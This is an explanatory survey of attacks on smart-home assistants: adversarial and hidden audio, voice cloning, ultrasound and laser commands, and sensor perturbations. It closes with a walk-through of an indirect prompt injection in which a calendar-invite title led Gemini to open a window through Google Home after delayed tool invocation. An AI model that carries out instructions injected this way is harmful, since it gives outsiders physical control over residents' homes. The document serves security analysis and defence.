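| Full gradient estimate for one second of audio | Scores | 16,001 per step | 44 hours per step |
| Early attack on the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech | Scores | About 300,000 | 35 days |
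| FakeBob | Scores | About 5,000 | 14 hours |
| Devil's Whisper | Confidence scores | About 1,500 | 4 hours |
| OCCAM | Final answer | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| NI-OCCAM | Nothing | 0 | None |

Any resident would notice 83 hours of strange noises. An attacker could buy the same speaker and run the search in their own home, but it would probably go wrong. Background noise can make a sound work on one play and fail on the next, and each misleading result sends the search in the wrong direction.

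### When the attacker sees nothing

An attacker who gets no answers can develop the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. With white-box access to the surrogate, they can calculate the gradient directly. To avoid relying on one model, they can use K surrogates and choose the perturbation δ that minimises

L(f₁(x + δ), t) + L(f₂(x + δ), t) + … + L(f_K(x + δ), t)

while keeping δ small. Here L measures how far each surrogate's output is from the wanted answer t.

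Some attackers train the surrogate themselves by querying the target and using its answers as labels. Devil's Whisper uses its 1,500 queries this way. Wang and colleagues doubt that such copies can match large commercial models. Attackers can avoid these queries by downloading a public model instead.

Transfer often fails because the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes this as overfitting. Transfer can fail even between speech recognition models of the same design. The attacker may not discover the failure until the recording is played in the victim's home.

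Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, reduced the problem by using four downloadable surrogates of two types. Two were convolutional networks, which are good at picking up short local patterns, and two were transformers, which relate distant parts of a recording. The resulting recordings had a 100% success rate against 16 open-source recognisers and four online services, and against two voice assistants from about 10 cm away.

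Some of this success may come from ordinary speech recognition. The perturbation starts as a quiet copy of the spoken command mixed into a song, and a good recogniser can pick out a faint voice. When Zheng and colleagues tested this for NI-OCCAM, simply mixing commands into music worked in 10 of 50 tests on voice assistants, and optimising the recordings raised that to 26.

It is easier to make a transcript wrong than to make it say something specific. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used the public model Whisper-small as their only surrogate. They changed the features that a speech encoder extracts from a recording and then turned them back into speech, as

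x′ = V(E(x) + δ)

where E is the encoder and V the program that regenerates the sound. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the correct text. It rose from 5% to 75% on Whisper-small itself. On models the attack had not used, it reached 53% for Whisper-large, 40% for HuBERT and 42% for Wav2Vec2. Human listeners still transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of about 5%.

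Each recording took about ten seconds to produce on one graphics processor. In a home, this attack could stop an assistant from understanding a call for help, but it would not let a burglar choose the command that opens the door.

### One perturbation for many inputs

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation works on many inputs, so an attacker can prepare it without knowing what the resident will say or when. The attacker chooses one δ that minimises

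the average of L(f(x + δₛ), t) over many recordings x and time shifts s

with a limit on the size of δ. Here δₛ is the same sound starting at a different moment. The calculation needs gradients, so an outsider would normally develop the sound on a surrogate. One such perturbation against voice authentication had a 95.1% success rate on digital recordings across different speakers and phrases, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*.

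Wang and colleagues describe two weaknesses of AdvPulse, an attack that plays a short universal sound over a resident's speech. It has difficulty producing multi-word commands, and a resident who keeps talking can disrupt it.

A fixed sound is also easy to train against. Liao and colleagues tested Muting Whisper, a universal sound placed before speech to stop the Whisper model from transcribing it. The sound raised the word error rate to 99.5% on an unprotected model, but only to about 6% on models trained with adversarial examples, which is close to their normal rate.

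### From an audio file to a real room

Playing a perturbation through a loudspeaker changes it before it reaches the model. Close to the source, sound drops by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance. Moving a speaker from 15 cm to 2.4 metres from the microphone therefore lowers the sound level by about 24 decibels, though echoes in a room reduce the loss. Turning up the volume compensates for distance but makes the sound easier to notice. Still, Zheng and colleagues cite a white-box attack that succeeded 90% of the time at up to six metres.

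Walls and furniture reflect the sound, so delayed copies overlap with the original. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, and household noise covers others. Timing matters too, because speech models process sound in short windows and the attacker cannot control where each window begins.

The product may also filter the sound before recognition in ways the attacker does not know. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a filter that removed high frequencies reduced the word error rate caused by one standard attack from 61% to 16%. The error rate caused by their own attack fell only from 75% to 68%.

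The usual answer is to optimise the perturbation over many simulated conditions. The attacker minimises

Σ L(f(r(x + δ)), t)

where each r is a simulation of one room and its equipment. A perturbation that works in hundreds of simulated rooms has a better chance in a real one that the attacker has never measured.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested how much this helps. He simulated more than 700 rooms with different wall, speaker and microphone positions, and added random time shifts and the limited frequency range of ordinary audio equipment. He then played each finished attack ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop. The best version produced exactly the intended text in four of ten plays. It succeeded once without time shifts and never without simulated rooms.

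Ten plays are too few to measure a success rate, because four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The word error rate, measured against the intended text, is more convincing. It rose from 9% with the simulated rooms to 87% without them.

The result is weak, given that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. The best version took 11.5 hours to generate, and listeners still heard it as noise. Protopopov was surprised that a penalty for audible changes improved the success rate. But the penalty also made the optimisation run over ten times as long, so the extra computation may explain the improvement.

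### Transfer between wearable sensors

Wearables raise a different transfer problem, because the same activity produces different readings depending on the wearer and the sensor's position. In *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) tested this with accelerometer data from three public datasets of 30, 10 and 7 people. They edited windows of 128 readings (2.56 seconds) to fool one model, then gave them to another.

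An untargeted attack counted as successful if the second model gave any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if the model gave the chosen label, "sitting".

| Difference between the two models | Any wrong label | "Sitting" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model, trained on the same data | High in most cases | 0 to 76% |
| Different people | High, but lower in the everyday dataset | Unsuccessful |
| Chest sensor to ankle sensor | 0 to 40% | Almost 0 |
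| Wrist sensor to chest sensor | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| 30-person dataset to 10-person dataset | Up to 40% | 0 |
| 7-person dataset to 30-person dataset | Up to 83% | Up to 12% |

The highest success rates between datasets required very large changes to the readings. Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed each reading, on a scale from −1 to 1, to move by as much as 0.9. With a limit of 0.1, one method still fooled the model trained on the 30-person dataset 87% of the time, but its edited windows fooled the model trained on the 10-person dataset only 0.2% of the time.

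Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that perturbations transfer when two models have learned similar features, and attribute the high wrist-to-chest success rates to the sensors being close together. Their data make that explanation doubtful. The chest model correctly classified only 24% of unaltered wrist data, which is about as low as the accuracy in the other position tests. The success rates also exclude windows that the chest model already misclassified, so "more than 90%" refers only to the small share it had classified correctly.

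The failure of most targeted attacks is only partly reassuring for fall detection, because an untargeted attack can also suppress the alarm. If a model chooses only between "fall" and "no fall", any wrong label for a real fall has this effect. With a model that chooses between six activities, an untargeted attack might only turn "walking" into "climbing stairs".

### What "black-box" leaves out

A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but may or may not be able to alter the data going into it. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, November 2025), a wearable sends motion readings to an online service for analysis. The attacker can see the service's predictions and alter the readings before the device uploads them.

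They trained a second neural network, called a trigger generator, to calculate a perturbation for each input. It minimises

L(wanted label, predicted label) + λ‖δ‖²

where the first term rewards the wrong answer and the second keeps the change small. They tested it on one model that identifies people by their gait and two that recognise activities.

| Dataset | People | Attack success rate | Average change to a reading | Success of random noise |
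|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait authentication | 118 | 91% | 0.22 | 7% |
| MotionSense activities | 24 | 98% | 0.08 | 20% |
| UCI activities | 30 | 97% | 0.09 | 67% |

The random noise changed readings by 0.5 on average, so the generated perturbations were smaller and more effective. The 67% in the last row suggests that the UCI model was already fragile.

In the main tests, the attacker had 70% of the data used to train the target model. Chathoth and Lee then repeated the experiment with separate data. The attack's success rate stayed at 95% or higher on the activity models but fell to 81% on gait, and to 54% on gait when the attacker had much less data.

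It is unclear whether the attack would work with predicted labels alone. Chathoth and Lee train the generator by backpropagation, so an attacker would need the target model's gradients or a way to estimate them from many queries. The paper does not explain how an attacker would get this information from labels. The word "backdoor" is misleading because the attacker never alters the target model or its training. Under the NIST definitions, this is an evasion attack.

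For a resident, access to the sensor stream is the more important condition, because an attacker who has it can already inject false data. The generator's advantage is that its output stays close to the real signal, which could help it pass checks for copied or implausible data. Preventing anyone from altering the readings in transit would stop both attacks.

### Why a hidden model may not be very hidden

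Keeping a model secret protects it less when its maker builds it from public parts. Fang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's online speech service as a black box, but the service was running Whisper large-v2, which anyone could download. An attacker who knew this could have developed the perturbation on an exact copy with white-box access.

A public model may keep many of its weaknesses even after a manufacturer trains it further. Models trained separately on similar public data can also share weaknesses, which is Sah and Ghasemzadeh's general explanation for transfer. An attacker does not need to identify the model inside a product if several downloadable models behave enough like it.

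Updating the model offers some protection. Zheng and colleagues report that the Devil's Whisper attack failed against updated versions of Siri, and Fang and colleagues warn that older attacks may give different results because manufacturers keep updating their systems. A device that no longer receives updates loses this protection because its model stays the same for years.

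## Can a stranger's voice or a hidden sound command a voice assistant?

Many voice assistants will carry out a request from a stranger who speaks clearly and stands close enough. More elaborate attacks matter when the assistant accepts a command only from certain people, or when the attacker does not want anyone at home to notice. The table shows the path of a command from the microphone to the action.

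| Stage | What has to happen | Attacks on this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The sound registers | Ultrasound, laser light |
| Wake word | The assistant starts listening | Plain speech, near-miss wake words |
| Speaker verification | The voice passes for a resident's | Replayed recording, cloned voice, adversarial audio |
| Speech recognition | The transcript contains the wanted command | Garbled commands, adversarial audio |
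| Command | The assistant allows this speaker to do this | Plain speech, if nobody has restricted the command |

### Plain speech

*Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini in an ordinary living room. All three accepted harmless requests, such as playing music, from any human voice. Once the owner had enrolled a voice, they checked the speaker's voice for more sensitive requests, but only during the wake phrase. If the owner said "Hey Google", somebody else could finish the sentence and get the owner's private information.

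Before anyone had enrolled a voice, the Echo placed an Amazon order without a check and gave out the home address, while the Google speaker revealed details of the owner's contacts. The order would at least have gone to the owner's registered address. After enrolment, the Echo told a stranger that it did not know who was talking, but then offered to learn their voice and accepted their commands once it had.

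Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that Alexa woke for anyone and checked who was speaking only for a few actions, such as email and purchases. Google says its Voice Match system treats an unrecognised voice as a guest and withholds personal results. Guests can still play music from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, which also covers the newer assistant Gemini for Home, presents the feature mainly as a way to personalise music, calendars and commuting updates. An older version of Google's help text warned that someone with a voice similar to the owner's might be able to send email or view the calendar.

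Whether a stranger outside can command a voice assistant depends mostly on whether the window is open. A raised voice of 65 decibels at 1 metre falls to about 53 decibels at 4 metres, still far above the 31 decibels of background noise that Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues measured in their quiet room. An open window hardly reduces the voice further, but a closed one typically removes another 25 decibels or more, which would make the voice quieter than the background noise unless the person shouted.

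### Recordings and cloned voices

To give a guarded command, a stranger has to sound like the owner, at least during the wake phrase. The simplest way is to play a recording of the owner saying the phrase. This worked on all three speakers in the 2026 tests, though the HomePod accepted recordings only after a simple change to the playback.

Someone's wake phrase is easy to record cleanly at home, because residents say it many times a day and a flatmate or partner can leave a phone recording nearby. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues consider replay a minor threat, but their reason is that it is difficult to record the phrase cleanly in a public place.

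Voice cloning removes the need for that recording. The attacker trains a model on other speech by the victim, and the model then produces the wake phrase in the victim's voice. To decide whether the voice matches, a speaker verification system converts each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. It compares the new embedding a with the stored one b:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

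A perfect match gives 1.

Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers with two research models and two commercial services. They first tested the clones on SpeechBrain, an open-source verification system that accepts a voice if it scores above a threshold of 0.25. Clones from every method passed, and the best scored above 0.5.

They then played cloned wake phrases through a loudspeaker to locked phones. Instant clones, which need only a short sample of the victim's speech, never woke Siri or Samsung's Bixby. The services' high-quality modes did better, but they can require more than 20 recordings of set text, and even with the best method at least half the samples failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that Siri and Bixby are harder to fool than SpeechBrain, which accepts any words, because they compare the wake phrase with the owner's recordings of the same words and so learn the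 owner's way of speaking as well as the voice.

More recent laboratory results look alarming, but they also come from open-source models. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a leading verification model accepted only 0.01% of other people's genuine voices but let through a large share of clones. Training the cloning models took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker's voice was above 0.55, and genuine recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold strict enough to stop most of these clones would therefore sometimes reject the owner.

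Short commands are harder to clone well. In *Deepfake Voice Command Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems*, Micheletto, Orru and colleagues (2025) cloned 30 Italian speakers from about 90 seconds of speech each and fed commands such as "confirm" and "delete" directly into two open-source systems. With thresholds set to accept 99% of genuine recordings, both systems accepted about 94% of the clones. Also requiring a speech recogniser to transcribe the command with no more than one wrong letter cut acceptance of clones to 50%, but it cut acceptance of genuine recordings to 67%, which would have considerably inconvenienced real users.

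The 2026 living-room tests are the best evidence on actual speakers. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues used cloned voices only for the wake phrase and gave the rest of the command in another voice.

| Cloning tool | Speech used to make the clone | HomePod Mini | Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 90 seconds | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Resemble.AI | Unclear | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
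| SV2TTS | 13 seconds | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| XTTS v2 | 14 seconds | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

With XTTS v2, which is free to use online, 15 seconds of clear speech can now be enough to clone an owner's voice and pass as them on an Echo or a Google speaker. The HomePod accepted one clone, but when asked who was speaking, it gave the less certain answer "you sound like" the owner instead of its usual "you are". It also needed the owner's iPhone nearby for text messages, so a successful clone did not give access to every function.

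Only Resemble.AI's clone fooled the HomePod, so it matters what speech Resemble.AI needed, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its description of the method says that the speaker had to read set phrases, which a victim is unlikely to do for an attacker. Its conclusion says that any recording, such as a television interview, is enough.

The tests also covered very few enrolled voices, in a quiet room, from no more than a metre away. Each result in the table comes from at least ten trials, but repeating a test on one person is weak evidence of how it would turn out for another. An earlier study of 140 people, summarised in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Hello Me, Meet the Real Me*, found that more than 30% of cloned commands got past Google Assistant and Siri. The rate differed markedly between the two assistants and, on Apple devices, between men and women. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), synthesised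 commands got past Alexa 62% of the time on average, and at least two worked for each of the 14 participants.

A device that usually rejects a cloned voice can still accept it occasionally. In a separate check, Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues played two XTTS voice clones 50 times each to a device, which accepted three of the 100 attempts. They do not name the device, but only the HomePod rejected XTTS in the main tests.

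Voice-cloning tools have become easier to use since 2023, but the differences between products have stayed much the same, with Alexa the most permissive and Apple the strictest. How the newest assistants compare is unknown, because the HomePod in the 2026 paper ran software version 16.6, from 2023, and none of these studies tested Gemini for Home.

### Near-miss wake words and garbled commands

An assistant can also wake when nobody has said its name. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find made-up words that sound like wake phrases, then played them in a standard male synthetic voice. The best one woke an Echo, a Google Home and Siri every time, and Bixby in 80% of attempts.

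Their published rates do not support their claim that Alexa is the most vulnerable because its wake word is short. The three best words for the Google Home all worked every time, while for both the Echo and Siri, two worked every time and the third worked 80% of the time. A short wake word may have more soundalikes, but they did not report how many they found.

Words that sound like the wake phrase are of limited use to an attacker, because people also tend to mistake them for the real phrase, so they conceal little, and saying "Alexa" is easier. For residents, the more likely problem is that an ordinary conversation contains a soundalike and the assistant then records and processes whatever comes next.

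Garbled commands are meant to sound like noise to people but still be recognised as speech by a machine. Some methods rebuild a command from a coarse summary of its sound. Others reverse short slices of the command or speed it up. Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods, along with adversarial audio, first by uploading the files to online speech services and then by playing them through a loudspeaker about half a metre from the device. The table gives successes out of ten.

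| Method | Google's speech service | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rebuilt from a coarse summary | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Short slices reversed | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Command speeded up | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper (hidden in music) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK (altered rhythm and intonation) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of each rate, but a gap between nine and one is far too large to be chance.

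The garbled commands that worked were also only partly garbled. On a standard measure of intelligibility, Wang and colleagues found that the command rebuilt from a coarse summary scored 0.57, high enough that people could probably make out some of the words. A method that scored 0.06 failed on every service and device. The services also recognized long phrases such as "turn on airplane mode" better, because they could infer the unclear parts from the rest. Garbled wake words, which offer no such context, all failed. An attacker would therefore have to say the wake word clearly before playing the noise, which defeats much of the purpose of hiding the command.

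SMACK, the most successful method on the devices, changes the delivery of an ordinary sentence so that the recogniser wrongly transcribes it as a similar one. The method adds no noise, and anyone in the room can hear the sentence.

### Why success on the service did not carry over

Customers who upload files to a company's online speech service want a transcript of whatever is there, even if the recording is poor. A smart speaker from the same company sits in a living room all day and has to ignore most of what it hears. Wang and colleagues believe that manufacturers make their assistants less responsive to noisy sound to avoid accidental activation, and that this also blocks many attacks.

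They tested the idea by replaying enrolled wake phrases with white noise in the background. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

so 15 decibels means that the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise, and 0 decibels means that they are equal. All the assistants responded reliably at 15 decibels or more. At 5 decibels, Google Assistant still woke 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never.

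FakeBob, the attack on speaker recognition that estimates gradients from scores, needed a much louder perturbation than this to work when played over the air. The perturbation was about as powerful as the speech it was added to, a ratio of about 0 decibels. Siri and Bixby would probably have ignored such a sound even if the voice had matched. FakeBob's samples fooled the models they were made for in all ten digital tests but failed on SpeechBrain, Google Assistant, Siri and Bixby.

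Travelling through the air also weakens a perturbation, and the device processes the sound before recognising it. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues mixed plain spoken commands, at the same power, into the music that had carried the Devil's Whisper commands. The assistants recognised all the spoken commands, so the music was not drowning them out and the distance was not too great for speech. The most likely explanation is that the device's processing removed the fine detail that the perturbation depended on.

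Finally, a voice assistant gives an attacker no score to work from.

### Why VoxCloak did better

In August 2024, eight months after Wang and colleagues published their results, a different attack, VoxCloak, succeeded on Siri, Google Assistant, Bixby and four Chinese assistants (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers*). It targets the feature extractor, the part of a speaker verification system that condenses the sound before the rest of the model compares it with the owner's voice. Developers tend to reuse a few public designs for this part, so an attacker can practise on a copy.

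The attacker starts with a recording x of their own voice and a recording v of the victim, and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖g(x + δ) − g(v)‖ + α × (audible part of δ)

where g is the feature extractor and α sets how much weight to give to hiding the change. Simulated room echoes make the result more robust. People who listened to the finished recordings usually recognised the attacker's voice, although the extractor had produced features close to the victim's.

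These recordings, played from 0.8 metres, woke the seven assistants in 147 of 210 tests (70%). In 15 tests with each of two loudspeakers, Siri woke 12 and 12 times, Google Assistant 11 and 12, and Bixby 7 and 6. Several differences explain why these results look so much worse than those from 2023.

VoxCloak's perturbations were quieter than FakeBob's, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 18 decibels against Siri and above 20 against the other assistants. Wang and colleagues found that assistants still respond reliably at these ratios, so VoxCloak avoided the noise rejection that probably stopped FakeBob.

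The attacker in the tests on assistants also had better recordings than Ge and colleagues assume, which is one recording of the victim long enough to pass the voice check. Their volunteers had recorded wake phrases, so the attacker apparently had the victim saying the words that the device verifies. Someone with that recording could simply play it. VoxCloak's advantage is that a victim who overhears the attack will not recognise their own voice. Laying the attacker's recording over the victim's, with no calculation, woke the assistants in about a third of the tests.

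Ge and colleagues also set a lower bar for success, counting an attack as successful if the assistant woke within two attempts. If attempts were independent, a 70% chance over two would correspond to about 45% for one. They did not issue a sensitive command after waking the assistant, although the 2026 tests suggest that waking the device is most of the difficulty. Their phones ran iOS 14.3 and Android 11, both more than three years old by then.

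Ge and colleagues also ran FakeBob against the same seven assistants, and it mostly failed, with one or two successes in 15 on Siri and three on Google Assistant. The two studies agree about the older attack, because with samples this small, none in ten and two in 15 could easily come from the same underlying rate.

Distance is the main obstacle in a home. Ge and colleagues measured its effect on attacks against Siri on a phone and against two smart speakers, Alibaba's Tmall Genie and Xiaomi's Xiaoai. The figures are successes out of 15.

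| Distance | Siri | Tmall Genie | Xiaoai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 m | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 m | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 m | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At 4 metres, both smart speakers also rejected their real owners at least about a third of the time. An attacker who can put a loudspeaker within 2 metres of the device is usually already inside the home and could speak to it directly.

### Ultrasound and lasers

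Some attacks use no audible sound. DolphinAttack, an older demonstration described in Speech Technology's *When Dolphins Attack*, placed voice commands on ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. It made an iPhone start a FaceTime call and switched a phone to airplane mode.

The attack relies on an imperfection in microphones. Their output is not exactly proportional to the sound s that reaches them, and a better approximation is

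output = a × s + b × s²

Suppose s is an ultrasonic tone c whose strength follows a spoken command m, so that s = (1 + m) × c. The squared term, s², then contains 2m × c². Because c² has a steady component, a copy of m appears at ordinary speech frequencies. A filter that removes ultrasound after this point does not remove that copy.

Early ultrasound attacks travelled through the air and needed a clear path to the device. According to CPO Magazine's *Voice Assistants Have a Variety of Underlooked Vulnerabilities*, researchers later sent ultrasound through solid surfaces, such as a table touching both the phone and the attacker's equipment. A laser can also deliver a command, because some microphones respond to a beam whose brightness follows the command's waveform. The beam can pass through a closed window, which blocks most airborne ultrasound, but the attacker has to aim it at the microphone.

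Neither method bypasses speaker verification on its own. If the device checks whose voice says the wake phrase, the attacker still needs the owner's voice to encode in the ultrasound or laser beam. The assistant may also reply aloud, and anyone in the room would hear it. None of the tests from 2023 to 2026 described above included ultrasound or lasers, so it is unclear how well current smart speakers resist them.

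### Liveness detection

Liveness detection checks whether the sound came from a person who is present, so it could stop even recordings and clones that match the voice perfectly.

Some detectors look for traces that loudspeakers leave in a sound's spectrum. Others emit ultrasound and use the reflections to sense the movements of the person talking. A smart speaker can also compare the signals from its microphones, because sound spreads differently from a mouth than from a loudspeaker. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) presents such a detector, which Wang and colleagues had already discussed in 2023 under the name ArrayID.

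Wang and colleagues tested Void, a defence that analyses the spectrum of the audio. It stopped every sample from FakeBob and Devil's Whisper, but let through 26% of simple replays and 20% of SMACK samples. They report the share of cloned voices it let through as 18% in their table and 10% in their text. Void also wrongly rejected 23% of live human speech.

At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have four or five of them refused daily to stop an attack that may never happen, and people would soon switch the detector off. The refusals would probably also affect some people more than others. If a detector has learned what typical speech looks like, it may repeatedly reject someone whose speech is slow, hoarse or slurred after a stroke, while other members of the household rarely notice it. None of these tests includes separate results for people with atypical speech.

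Some disabled people use a synthetic voice to operate their assistant, so a detector that treats every synthetic voice as an attack locks them out.

Detectors that work only from the recorded sound have a similar problem. Micheletto and colleagues tested a standard fake-speech detector on their recordings without retraining it, as a manufacturer might when adding one to a product. It rejected 40% of genuine speech. It missed 4% to 7% of the clones of a male speaker, but 17% to 35% of the clones of a female speaker.

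A cloned voice can succeed much more often if the attacker adapts it to evade detectors. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner removed the cues that such detectors rely on and achieved success rates of up to 99% within six attempts. The attack succeeded less often against Amazon Connect, a commercial system for call centres. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports success rates of 10% after one four-second attempt and over 40% within thirty seconds for that system.

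Kassis and Hengartner attacked through apps and telephone lines, which do not require playing the sound to a microphone in the room, so their results do not show that the same changes would fool a detector that senses where a sound comes from. They wrote in 2023 that Siri and Google Assistant used no fake-speech detectors. However, the HomePod initially rejected recordings, which suggests that Apple has since added some protection or already had it.

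A more basic limit of liveness detection is that it will accept a stranger speaking through the window, because the stranger is a live person. It helps only alongside a check of whose voice it is, and makes most sense for a few risky commands, where an occasional refusal is tolerable. It should never be able to block a call for help from someone who has fallen.

### Which voice attacks to expect

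Residents should expect unwanted commands to come from people speaking normally within earshot, such as a child ordering something, a guest asking for the owner's appointments, or a neighbour turning off the lights through an open window as a joke. Accidental activation is also common enough to plan for. Both are usually minor, unless the assistant can spend money or open a door.

Replay and cloning are realistic threats from someone who knows the household. A former partner probably has hours of voice messages, far more than the 14 seconds that XTTS needed, and may know what the assistant controls. They still have to get the sound into the room. If their old login to the app still works, they can control the devices without a cloned voice.

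A stranger has little reason to use garbled commands, adversarial audio, ultrasound or lasers against an ordinary home. All of them require equipment near the device or a line of sight to it, and most work less reliably than a clear voice. They make more sense against a specific target who would notice a spoken command.

Enrolling the residents' voices and moving the smart speaker away from windows both help. Restricting what voice commands can do helps more, because it works whether the voice is real, recorded or cloned. A spoken PIN protects only partly, because anyone nearby can overhear it. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's user forum, ElPell complains that Gemini on a watch would not open the garage door and directed them to the phone app instead. This restriction is inconvenient for someone arriving by bicycle, but it also prevents anyone from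 opening the garage with a voice command to Gemini.

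## Can a message, a recording or a television operate the house?

Assistants built on language models can act on instructions that no resident has spoken. In 2025, researchers sent a calendar invitation containing instructions to one of their own accounts. When they asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming meetings and then thanked it for the answer, it opened a window in the apartment. The attack needed no altered sound or nearby loudspeaker, so it avoided most of the obstacles that make voice attacks unreliable.

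A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. In an assistant, the sequence contains the maker's instructions s, the resident's request u and any data d that the assistant has fetched, such as emails or calendar entries. The model calculates

p(next token | s, u, d)

Nothing in this calculation ensures that the model follows instructions only from s and u. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to respect them, but the markers are also tokens, and an outsider can imitate them. Ordinary calendar software does not have this problem, because its code does nothing with a meeting's title except display it.

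Prompt injection exploits this mixing of instructions and data. It is direct when the user supplies the malicious instructions, and indirect when an outsider places them in content that the assistant reads for the user. Indirect injection is the main concern for households.

Injected text can operate physical devices because assistants now have tools, which are functions such as "list today's events" or "run a home command". The model writes the name of a tool and its settings, and the assistant's software runs it. Anyone who can influence what the model writes can therefore influence the device. A connected window, for example, receives a valid command from the owner's account, just as it would from someone with an old login. Speaker verification does not prevent this, because the resident's own voice starts the exchange.

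### How a calendar invitation opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the fullest account of such an attack in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They tested Gemini's web and phone apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and has no expertise in machine learning.

The attacker begins by sending a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Under the most permissive calendar setting, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if they haven't accepted it. A stricter setting allows this only for known senders, which would not stop a former partner or a colleague.

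Next, the resident makes a routine request, such as asking what is on their calendar this week. Gemini's central model, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. The calendar agent fetches the entries, including the one with the malicious title, and passes them to the orchestrator.

Google had tried to contain this kind of problem by keeping each agent's working data private and preventing agents from starting one another. But the orchestrator had to see the calendar agent's output to answer the question, and it was allowed to start the home agent.

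The injected instructions made Gemini wait for an ordinary remark, such as "thanks", before acting, because Google's safeguards stopped injected text from starting an unrelated agent straight away. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published this technique, known as delayed tool invocation. When the resident thanked Gemini, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the window. Other invitations switched on the boiler or the lights.

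The attack is also easy to repeat, because sending the same invitation to a thousand people costs almost nothing.

### What the 73% rating measures

Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios and rated 73% of the threats as high risk or above.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing calendar details, phishing |
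| High | Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of these 14 (71%) are high or above. The published figure matches 11 of 15, which would result from counting video streaming by calendar and by email separately. The paper describes all 14 as demonstrated, but three were not new demonstrations. Rehberger had already shown the disinformation attack, and Nassi and colleagues inferred the phishing and worm scenarios from their spam and email-theft attacks.

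They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each threat gets an impact rating, which is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. It also gets a likelihood score, the average of six factors marked from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks, the paper's descriptions of equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction give

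(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level.

The share rated high or above hardly depends on the exact marks, because the total of 15 would have to fall to 10 before any threat dropped out of that group. The definition of "likelihood" matters more. Here it means how easy the attack is to attempt, and it leaves out how often an attempt works and how many people would want to try. An invitation that failed nine times out of ten would therefore get the same score as one that always worked.

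In the impact ratings, opening a window is rated critical because someone could photograph the resident through it, while the risk of a burglar climbing in is rated one level lower, as severe. Many residents would reverse that order for a ground-floor bedroom.

### Google's first response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and then extended confirmations to more sensitive actions, including control of devices. It also improved its filtering of suspicious links and the classifiers that check content for malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and concluded that the defences worked. In its reply, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them on working accounts.

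An older restriction appears in Google's help text from November 2024, quoted in Willison (2024). Gemini's Google Home extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and gave the user a link to the Google Home app instead. It could control lights, heating and window coverings.

None of the 14 scenarios unlocks a door, so the restriction may have prevented the worst outcome. But the help text did not name windows, and an open window can also let in a burglar. A limit based on device type needs to cover every device that gives access to the house.

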